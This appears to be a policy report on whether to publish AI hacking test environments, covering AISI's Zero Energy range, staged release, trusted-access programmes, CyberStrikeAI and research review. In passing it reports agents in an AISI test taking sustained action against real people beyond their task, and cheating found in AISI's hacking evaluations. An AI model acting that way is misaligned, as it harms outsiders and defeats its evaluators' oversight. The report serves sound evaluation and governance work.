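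Some supporters of open release oppose publishing this kind of material. *ten thousand cyber labs for training and eval* presents TarantuBench, a set of 10,000 AI-generated vulnerable web applications, and argues that security tools are mostly best as open source, except for anything that may contain previously unknown vulnerabilities or the code to exploit them. TarantuBench's flaws are in applications made for the benchmark, so publishing them doesn't expose anyone's website. But these applications are less realistic, and the author warns that a model trained mainly on them may learn the benchmark's version of security instead of the real one.

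Another solution is to test on real flaws but publish only the results. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* also uses nonpublic vulnerabilities, but it withholds the private targets, the raw records of the attacks and the solutions. It releases anonymised outcomes and the material needed to reproduce the overall analysis. Outsiders can therefore check the analysis but can't run another model on the same flaws, and letting them do so was the main point of the Fudan release.

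For the zero-days, though, releasing them openly would not have preserved that ability for long. Once people can download an unpatched flaw and write about it, later models may learn the answer in training. Contamination and misuse are therefore both reasons to hold these tasks back until a fix is available and then release them as known vulnerabilities. The Fudan team did this in some cases. If it had done so in all 18, outsiders could still have tested on 92 web flaws and on the networks, except for the network task that depends on a new flaw.

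A realism threshold would not have caught this problem, because an unpatched WordPress flaw is just as useful to an attacker in a single container with no network, honeypots or simulated defender. Such a flaw also gives attackers unusually direct uplift, since they don't have to train anything. Better free models reduce that uplift only if they can find the same flaw unaided. A reviewer could deal with the listed zero-days by asking for proof that each one has been fixed. That check would have missed the ComfyUI flaw, which nobody knew about until an agent found it, so the reviewer would also need the team to commit to reporting whatever its agents discover.

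## Zero Energy: a government test network described to the public

Anyone can download part of AgentCyberRange and apply for access to the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been less open with Zero Energy, a test network whose first results it published on 1 December 2026. Outsiders can read about the network and its results, but a limited search found no copy they could run. This matters because British officials are already citing AI's progress in hacking as a reason for organisations to reconsider their defences.

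### A hardened network

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, helped review Zero Energy's security architecture.

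*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate Windows domains, which manage accounts and permissions for its corporate, management and research parts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. AgentCyberRange had no Windows domains of this kind. The attacking agent starts on its own machine, which can reach the network, but it has no company account. It has to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, and AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond that goal.

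AISI's earlier ranges each contained a deliberately planted weak path. A planted path guarantees that the range can be solved, and it gives evaluators a list of steps for scoring an unfinished attack, such as the 32 steps of "The Last Ones". Zero Energy has no planted path, so it lacks both advantages. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were weak or the network was secure. But a success is stronger evidence of skill than it was on the earlier ranges, because the agent has to find a weakness that the designers were trying to avoid.

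### Two models that always got in

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's 12th run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model use. The model's median run took about three times as long. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra because it finished sooner, as both cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour.

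A model with a true success rate of 78% would win 12 runs in a row about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is unlikely to be much lower than that. Sol's failures are harder to interpret because a limited search did not find how many attempts it made. By the same standard, 12 failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 22%, and three failures with a rate of up to 63%.

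All these runs also had the same target, so they show that the Astra models can reliably break into Zero Energy, but not what share of hardened networks they could break into. Results on a single network tend to be all-or-nothing, and improvement looks more gradual across a large set of tasks. For example, on one of the private test suites in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

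In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones". AISI later reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. When the Astra results came out, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached the level of hacking ability the company calls "Critical". Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The NCSC had helped review the network, so its response is not independent confirmation of the test.

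### How the network differs from a real one

AISI has openly described how Zero Energy is unrealistic, and Zorz summarises the differences. Probably the most important is that, although software on the machines provided automatic protection, no security team or AI system was there to investigate warnings, disconnect a machine or change a password. The results therefore show that an agent can get in if nobody interferes for 15 hours, but they don't show that it could finish before somebody stopped it.

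Leaving out responders also hides differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% without responders. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the attack and ending it. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would then succeed about 45% of the time (0.95 to the power 15.4), and one of GPT-6 Astra's median length about 11% of the time.

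In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), researchers added AI defenders to test networks, and in two set-ups the defenders kept the attacker from capturing any flags. This shows that an active defence can change the result completely, which supports the call by Sperisen and colleagues for tests with active defenders. The experiments predate the Astra models, however, so they don't show that a similar defender would have protected Zero Energy.

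Some of the usual protections were also missing. AISI turned off a group of Windows features that isolate sensitive parts of the system, including one that guards login secrets, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This is a literal case of what Hicks and colleagues call the virtualisation gap. The agents were trying to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password, so protection for login secrets might have slowed them down, though we can't tell from the experiment by how much. The software also lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. A success in November may therefore be a better guide to how agents would do against a company a few months behind on updates than against one that installs them promptly.

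An error in the router's configuration let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside. An agent's success therefore doesn't show that it could have got through the outer layer of defence. AISI had set out to test a carefully secured network, and the error made it less secure than intended, though still realistic in that real companies make configuration errors too.

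Other differences may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy has no real users, so an agent can't trick an employee into revealing a password, and it has none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a working company. It also has no cloud services for managing accounts, although AISI says most organisations use them. Leaving them out could have made the attack easier or harder, since they add both defences and things to attack. The results are little evidence of how the models would deal with them.

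The goal was also narrow, since a run succeeded once the agent had recovered the administrator's scrambled password. A criminal would still have to steal data or disrupt the company's work, and might be noticed while doing so.

AISI also says that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The experiment did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, or what an agent could learn by practising in the network.

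These caveats make it hard to sum up realism in one number. Turning the missing Windows protections back on would make Zero Energy more realistic and harder to attack. Adding careless employees and neglected servers would also make it more realistic, but probably easier to attack. A reviewer who knew only that a new version was more realistic could not tell whether agents would find it harder, let alone whether attackers would learn more from it.

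### What AISI has released

AISI has published a blog post and a technical report on Zero Energy, which outline the design and give the results and caveats. AISI is generally willing to share its software. It released its testing platform, Inspect, in 2024 and later published dozens of tests for language models. In 2026 it added tools for reading the records of agents' work and for deciding when a test has run long enough. But no post in AISI's list, which runs to autumn 2026, announces the release of a cyber range.

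A limited search found no stated reason for keeping Zero Energy private, such as misuse, contamination or cost. AISI may have given one elsewhere, but until it is found, there is no basis for citing the network as an environment that a government judged too dangerous to publish.

When to reconsider the secrecy would depend on the reason for it. If the only concern is contamination, the case for secrecy weakens once the leading models solve the range every time, though the range may still be a good test for weaker models. If the concern is misuse, perfect scores aren't enough to justify releasing the range, because they don't show whether attackers could use it to improve the models they actually have.

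The records of the attacks may be more sensitive than the network itself. In a range with planted flaws, a solution mostly reveals what the designer put there. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the agents must have relied on accidental errors or on weaknesses in ordinary software and how people configure it. Some of what they found, such as the router error, may apply only to this network, but other parts might work elsewhere. A reviewer might therefore decide to release the network but withhold the records, or to release only the records that experts had checked.

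AISI's own experience suggests that running a test can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had given the agents internet access because attackers have it, and the agents misused it in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, and it ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November.

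A laboratory that downloaded a cyber range and put a similar agent in it would need its own controls, even if the range contained nothing useful to a criminal. Those controls would make the test less realistic, since an agent with restricted internet access is less like a real attacker. An evaluator could reasonably refuse to share a range with people who can't contain the agents they test, but that isn't evidence that AISI kept Zero Energy private for this reason.

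### Private ranges for paying customers

Other private ranges are commercial products. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI's partner SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds others to order. It hosts the networks and can run many copies at once. In a brochure, SpecterOps (2026) says that its networks can challenge experienced security professionals, and quotes AISI thanking the company for its work on earlier ranges. These are a seller's claims, though the fact that AISI is a customer gives them some support. Hack The Box, known for its hacking exercises, also has a private range for AI, called AI Range.

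The seller of a hosted range has control that the publisher of a download doesn't. Customers can connect an agent to the network without receiving the files, and the seller can close their accounts. In this respect a hosted range is more like OpenAI's hosted models than like ExploitGym. But customers could still train agents there, so the protection depends on which customers the seller accepts, what its terms allow and whether it enforces them.

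Commercial access can also help with reproducibility. Two of the exercises in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* come from a provider called CYBER RANGES. The paper describes the layout and weaknesses of one, a company network with about 20 machines in seven segments. This network also contains malicious software and other traces of an earlier break-in, which Zero Energy lacks. If the provider still offers the exercise, another laboratory could pay to repeat the experiment. For a university with little money, this is worse than a free download but better than only a description.

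### What outsiders cannot check

Publishing Zero Energy would not by itself let most people reproduce the Astra results. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that ordinary customers face, and a university would need OpenAI's permission to use that version.

A copy of the network would allow tests of other models. UK AISI expects to test models from other companies in the future, but readers currently have results only for three from OpenAI, so they can't tell whether the best open-weight models can break into the network. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured earlier still holds, an open-weight model with similar ability could appear between January and April 2027. Independent researchers with access to the network could test new models themselves to see when this happens.

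To its credit, AISI disclosed the router error, but outsiders can't check whether there were others. Nguyen could find and correct NASim's errors because the simulator's code was public. A similar check on Zero Energy might change very little, or it might show that the agents got in mainly because of the router. The agents may also have cheated, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

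These losses are real, but they can be repaired without a public download. A second evaluator with secure facilities could receive the network, fix the router, switch on the missing protections, add defenders and run the models again. AISI's American counterpart is the obvious candidate. The two institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together and to share access to them, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At the median cost, another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000 in model usage. Hosting the network and containing the agents would cost more, but the five months of work to build the network have already been paid for.

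## Staged release, and what happens when a release is withdrawn

Giving Zero Energy to one more evaluator would be a small step between keeping it private and publishing it. In a staged release, a developer plans a series of such steps, with a check before each wider one, and stops if a check goes badly. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Since then, AI companies have mostly kept their strongest models on their own servers, where they can end a user's access, which is impossible once the user has downloaded the file.

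### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It instead released a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but expected its approach to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

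| Step in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published the full size |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

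OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the intervals between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions privately with selected partners. By August it had four research partners, which studied how people respond to machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output. OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the largest one.

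People rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy to work. OpenAI still released the full model, saying the small increase in credibility had made it more inclined to do so.

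OpenAI had listed the factors it would weigh, but it had not set a level for any of them at which it would stop. The propaganda experiment and the weak detector counted against release, and the credibility scores counted for it, so the outcome depended on judgement. Like the uplift formula, the credibility comparison can hide the total effect of several small steps. Comparing each model size only with the one before shows rises of 0.65 and 0.19 points, but not the total rise of 0.84.

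The lack of observed misuse was also weak evidence that none had occurred, because people who had downloaded the smaller versions could use them in private. OpenAI had found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for either and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

By November, other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer kept much from anyone. OpenAI said it had continued with the original plan partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

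### Disagreement over the lesson

Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI later came somewhat closer to the critics' view. In an early 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, it gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and linked that caution to its former belief that AI would reach human level in a sudden jump.

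Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account. He said the caution had nothing to do with a sudden jump. According to Brundage, OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked the company. He worried more that developers who dismiss past caution as alarmist may come to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay anything.

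The harmless outcome counts against the more dramatic predictions, but it doesn't show that the delay was a mistake, since nobody knew the outcome in February 2019. For anyone setting a threshold today, the more useful lesson may be how quickly the restriction lost its purpose. Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that a model of GPT-2's class by then cost about $20 to train from scratch. Withholding the model could only delay access to that capability, and the delay was useful because OpenAI and its partners used it for research.

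In 2020, OpenAI changed its approach for its next model, GPT-3, by letting customers send requests to its servers without giving them the model itself. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled choosing this method because it would help pay for the company's research and let it respond to misuse by changing people's access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found that closed or limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies.

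### Who gets access to hacking models

OpenAI and Anthropic now apply this kind of control to hacking through their programmes for approved users, which made the main ExploitGym experiments possible. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three.

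| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws |
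| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of power grids and other critical systems |

The models refuse approved users less often, but they still refuse some requests. How much approval relaxes the safeguards also depends on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every run, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and OpenAI relaxes them only under Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval on top of Red. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

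The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid account, a verified identity and a physical security key. An organisation may have to verify its business before OpenAI checks whether it is suitable, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government and sets no deadline.

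These procedures verify a person's identity and occupation, but a dishonest employee could still pass them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that vetting is not expected to prevent all misuse. Both companies also limit how approved users can pass on their access. Daybreak users may not extend it to their own customers, and Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product.

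### How access ends

An individual Daybreak user can lose approval by switching off the required account security or no longer having a qualifying key. Even after fixing the problem, the user must verify their identity again to regain access, and OpenAI may turn down the new application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose access until the number comes down.

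OpenAI has already had to revoke access to correct its own mistake. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue and asked them to apply again, which inconvenienced legitimate users.

Hosting also helps a company notice misuse. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Anthropic requires most participants in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse.

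A company that ends someone's access to a model can stop only future use. The former user still has any exploits the model wrote and any records of its successful attacks, and could train an open-weight model on those records. Similarly, a customer whose account on a hosted cyber range is closed can't train an agent there any further, but keeps the agent already trained.

An approval system for downloads is weaker still. If OpenCyberRange withdrew its approval from a PostExploitBench user, the user would keep the downloaded networks. Solaiman considers such systems technically unreliable, since approved users can send the files to someone else, but sees some value in the barrier. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the model afterwards, but the model leaked 12 days later.

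### A plan to train attackers for defence

Terry Yue Zhuo, the first author of the CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero papers, and three other researchers want defenders to build powerful hacking agents of their own. Their position paper of February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, starts from the economics of crime. A tailored attack used to take so much skilled labour that criminals reserved it for valuable targets and used generic tools on everyone else. An agent makes each attempt cheap, and an attempt is worth making whenever

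chance of success × value of a success > cost of the attempt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small company is worth $1,000 to a criminal. Hiring a specialist at $5,000 per attempt would always lose money, but using an agent at $5 per attempt would be profitable at any success rate above 0.5%. Even an agent that failed 99 times out of 100 would make money, so thousands of companies that had been too small to bother with would become targets.

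The four researchers argue that safeguards inside AI models will not prevent this. Removing exploits from a model's training data does not remove its general ability to reason about programs, refusals are easy to train away, and access controls fail once a model leaks or someone reproduces it. They conclude that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders need to use attacking agents to predict what those attacks will look like.

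To make this safe, they propose testing each version of an agent on standard hacking tasks and assigning it to a tier that determines where and how it may run. The agent would stay in cyber ranges with no route to the public internet. It would have limited tools, and tamper-evident logs would record everything it did. Its discoveries would become suggested fixes and material for training a second kind of agent, which would only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. Developers could release that second agent to the public.

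One of several objections discussed in the paper is that hacking is unusually hard to teach, because records of complex real attacks are scarce, agents handle specialist tools badly and attack methods keep changing. The researchers accept this, and add that success would create a harder problem, keeping the skills away from criminals. They suggest strict access controls. But they have already argued that such controls fail when a model leaks, so the plan depends on the range's operators never letting a copy of the model leak.

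Another objection is that criminals may avoid agents because they are unreliable and easy to notice. The researchers reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too, and that automating even part of an attack can change its economics. Evidence from later in 2026 supports them. The CyberStrikeAI case below is one of several real attacks of this kind. The last objection, that AI progress may stall, now looks weakest. The paper gave 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, and by June GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8%.

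The paper gives less attention to whether a purely defensive agent is possible. A test that confirms a repair often contains an input that triggers the original flaw, and an attacker can use that input until everyone has installed the fix. A model that has learned to diagnose flaws may also need little further training to exploit them. The researchers report no experiment on either point.

### Tiers for an environment

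The proposed tiers apply to agents, and an agent's score would determine where it may run. A usable threshold also needs specific score levels and someone to assign the tiers, but the researchers give no levels and do not say who would assign them.

Environments are also harder to assign to release tiers than agents are. A reviewer can rank agents by their scores on a fixed test, but a score obtained in an environment describes the agent that was put in it. The reviewer would instead have to measure the environment's uplift, which can rise as better free models appear. The environment might then belong in a stricter tier, but the reviewer could do nothing about copies already downloaded.

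The plan also calls for ranges that faithfully replicate real systems, and the researchers consider it straightforward to turn ranges into training environments for agents. Isolating a range protects the outside world from the agent, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the range. A laboratory could follow the proposed rules for agents exactly and still publish the range it had built to contain them.

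Staged release may be easier to adapt. A developer could publish a description and overall results, then offer hosted access to approved users, then give copies to a few laboratories, and finally let anyone download the files. Before each step, the developer or an outside committee could check how much the best open-weight model gains from training in the environment. Starting with a smaller version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, would be less informative, because a sample of two networks might give attackers little practice and attract no misuse even if the full set of eight taught an agent much more.

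### CyberStrikeAI: removal without recall

In November 2026 a security company tried to withdraw CyberStrikeAI, a free, open-source platform, after attackers had used it. The platform used AI agents to carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. Because it is a tool rather than a training environment, attackers could use it against their victims without training anything. The case still shows how much a publisher can undo after an open release.

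ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, acquired the project in late September. The code came with a warning to use it only on systems the user owned or had permission to test. In November the Russian security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After breaking in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI and went on to take full control of the domain. Later that month, the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned of automated attacks that used CyberStrikeAI and similar tools. The Italian agency said such agents let even loosely organised attackers operate at a scale that had previously required skilled people.

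ThreatBook then discontinued the open version and removed it from GitHub, as The Hacker News reported on 30 November in *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). By then, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, separate copies that other people can change and maintain. Some independent forks were still online after the removal. The count excludes people who downloaded the code without making a public copy.

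The removal may still have had some effect. ThreatBook no longer improves the tool for everyone, and new users have to find a copy and decide whether to trust it. ThreatBook warned that the remaining forks might be unsafe, but that warning is more likely to deter a careful security team than a criminal. Legitimate users may therefore have lost more than attackers did. No figures are available yet on whether attacks with CyberStrikeAI declined.

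The misuse also doesn't show how much the tool helped attackers. The Italian and Swiss warnings also named ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. If attackers could have done the same with one of those, CyberStrikeAI added little to their abilities, even though it was used in real crimes. ThreatBook would then also have achieved little by removing every copy.

A single case can't show how often attackers adopt open security tools. That requires comparing many published tools with many recorded attacks, as Paul Litvak did in a 2020 mapping. Even a complete mapping would show only how often attackers adopt the tools, not how much the tools add to what attackers can already do.

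### Misuse that leaves no trace

Investigators were able to identify CyberStrikeAI because attackers ran it during their attacks. A training environment would be much harder to connect to a crime. An attacker could download it, train an agent on a private server and then delete it, and the victim's logs would record only what the agent did. A developer who promises to withdraw an environment at the first sign of misuse may therefore never learn of any misuse. OpenAI was reassured in 2019 when it observed no misuse of GPT-2, but a lack of observed misuse would be even weaker evidence for an environment.

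This affects how much a reversible release is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an environment is worth 10 units a month to researchers as an open download and 6 units as a hosted service. There is a 10% chance that it also helps attackers, and if it does, it causes 200 units of harm a month in either form. The table covers two years, on the assumption that the owner of the hosted version shuts it down once misuse is discovered.

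| Form of release | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | 240 | 480 | −240 |
| Hosted, misuse noticed after 3 months | 131 | 60 | +71 |
| Hosted, misuse never noticed | 144 | 480 | −336 |

With these numbers, hosting is better than an open download only if the owner notices the misuse. The second row is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that closing the service ends all the harm, when agents that attackers have already trained would keep working. An owner who wants to be able to withdraw an environment therefore needs to record what customers' agents do there and have someone review the records. With an open download, the owner can refuse access only before the first copy is downloaded.

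## Who reviews a release: conferences, biosecurity boards and export law

Nobody can recall an environment once it has been downloaded, so an outside check has to happen before release. A limited search found no laboratory, institute or university with a committee that specifically reviews hacking environments. But other systems already handle comparable decisions. Academic conferences consider the ethics of papers and of the code published with them. The US government reviews biological research that could make a disease more dangerous, and export-control law restricts who may receive certain attack tools.

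| | Conference review | US life-science review | US export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Researchers who want to publish at the conference | Researchers who want federal funding | Anyone sending a controlled item abroad |
| When | After the research | Before funding, then during the project | Before the export |
| Test | Reviewers' ethical judgement | Whether the work could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | What the item is designed to do, who will receive it and how they will use it |
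| Who decides | The programme committee | The funding agency, advised by a central board | The Commerce Department, if the exporter needs a licence |
| What a refusal stops | Publication at that conference | Federal funding | That export, but not publication |

### Conference rules that favour release

*Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (USENIX, 2026) sets out the rules for the 2027 edition of USENIX Security, one of the four leading academic conferences on computer security. Reviewers assess the ethics of every study and its implications, and the programme committee may reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX no longer requires researchers to include a discussion of ethics, but strongly encourages it. It expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants researchers to focus that effort on "new and/or substantive risk of harm", a phrase it does not define.

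The rules on artifacts (code, data, models and benchmarks) are stricter. Every paper must have an appendix that lists its artifacts and explains how to get them or why they are unavailable. The conference accepts a paper only on condition that the researchers publish every artifact they can. USENIX gives "adversarial risk" as one example of a valid reason to withhold an artifact. For the 2026 edition, it said researchers might be unable to share zero-day exploits, but it still expected them to publish the rest. It warned that it would reject papers that withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason.

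These rules require researchers to justify keeping something private, which is a reasonable way to make science reproducible. A team could easily justify withholding an exploit for an unfixed flaw, but would find it harder to justify withholding a realistic company network, because nobody has measured how much such a network helps an attacker. The team could publish the network without explaining anything unless a reviewer objected.

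NeurIPS, which accepted the ExploitGym paper, has a separate ethics review. According to NeurIPS (2026), papers get this review mainly when someone on the programme committee flags them during ordinary review. Ethics reviewers describe possible harms and recommend changes, but the programme committee alone decides whether to accept a paper. It rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and in such cases has invited the researchers to revise and resubmit.

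NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.8%) in 2023, the most recent year for which a limited search found figures. The rate was 11.0% in the datasets and benchmarks track, where a new hacking environment would probably belong.

Few flagged papers come close to rejection. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 81 of the 447 submissions to the datasets track were flagged. Of these, 31 had a confirmed problem, and the ethics chairs considered four, fewer than one in a hundred submissions, severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. These counts are approximate, since the following year's report gives 112 flagged papers for the same track and year. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

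In 2023 reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers for inappropriate applications and 91 for privacy and security. Those categories also cover human rights and consent, so the published counts don't show how many of the papers concerned hacking.

The low rates may mean that few papers are dangerous, or that reviewers often fail to recognise danger. In 2022 reviewers flagged some papers unnecessarily and missed others they should have flagged. Of the 419 flagged papers in the main track, 115 had no stated category of concern, and a manual check found no apparent problem in 103 of those. To find papers that reviewers had missed, the chairs searched for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". A paper on a simulated company network would not match either term.

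USENIX has rejected far more papers over ethics, but mostly for missing paperwork. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that it rejected over 20% of first-round submissions to its 2025 conference, primarily because they lacked the newly mandatory ethics section. Over the whole year, the conference rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking its submission rules, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. The drop probably shows that researchers had learned to include the section, so it is weak evidence that their work had become safer.

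### When the code is already public

Conference reviewers usually see a paper after the researchers have finished the work, and often after the public has seen it too. USENIX lets researchers post a preprint, give talks and disclose vulnerabilities while their paper is under review. Each of the two rounds for the 2027 conference takes 100 days from submission deadline to decision, and a popular environment could spread widely in that time.

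The ExploitGym paper, with its ethics statement, was public in May 2026. The main ethics review period at NeurIPS ran from 6 to 20 July. An ethics reviewer who thought the environment too dangerous to release could have recommended changes to the paper, and the committee could have rejected it, but neither step would have removed any copies of the files.

Conferences can still influence what researchers release outside the review process. Researchers want their papers accepted, so a rule against publishing working exploits for unfixed flaws would probably change what they post themselves as well as what they submit, provided the rule is clear enough for them to apply on their own. Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers from the top four security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They found that requirements differed between conferences and changed from year to year,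 and that many researchers had little training in ethics. Several interviewees warned that too many rules would lead to mere compliance, with researchers asking a language model to write the ethics section.

Reviewers could also see projects earlier. Hantke and colleagues describe proposals for researchers to register studies before carrying them out, as is usual in medicine, and for review boards to assess them at that stage. Such a board could stop a team from putting unfixed flaws into a benchmark, but it could not measure how much an unbuilt environment would help attackers. That would require another check once the environment is finished.

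USENIX already has much of what a pre-release check would need. Researchers give reviewers an anonymous link to their artifacts, which must not change during the review, and reviewers must keep them confidential. A reviewer can therefore examine an environment before it is public. But USENIX doesn't require researchers to wait for the result before publishing the files. A conference could require this, at least for environments with unfixed flaws, though a team that disliked the delay could submit to another conference or post the files online.

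### Outcomes that trigger review in biology

Biologists in the United States face review much earlier, when they apply for funding. The government worries most about gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger properties. Scientists do this to predict how diseases may evolve and to develop vaccines, but an altered virus could escape the laboratory.

In May 2024 the government published a policy that relied largely on lists of the agents and experiments it covered. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the existing rules, gave it an A minus and called it much clearer and more specific than the old guidance, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended potentially dangerous federally funded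 research and called for a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy. Universities had already made plans to comply with that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. It applies to any biological agent, listed or not, and defines dangerous research by seven possible outcomes:

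1. The agent becomes more harmful.
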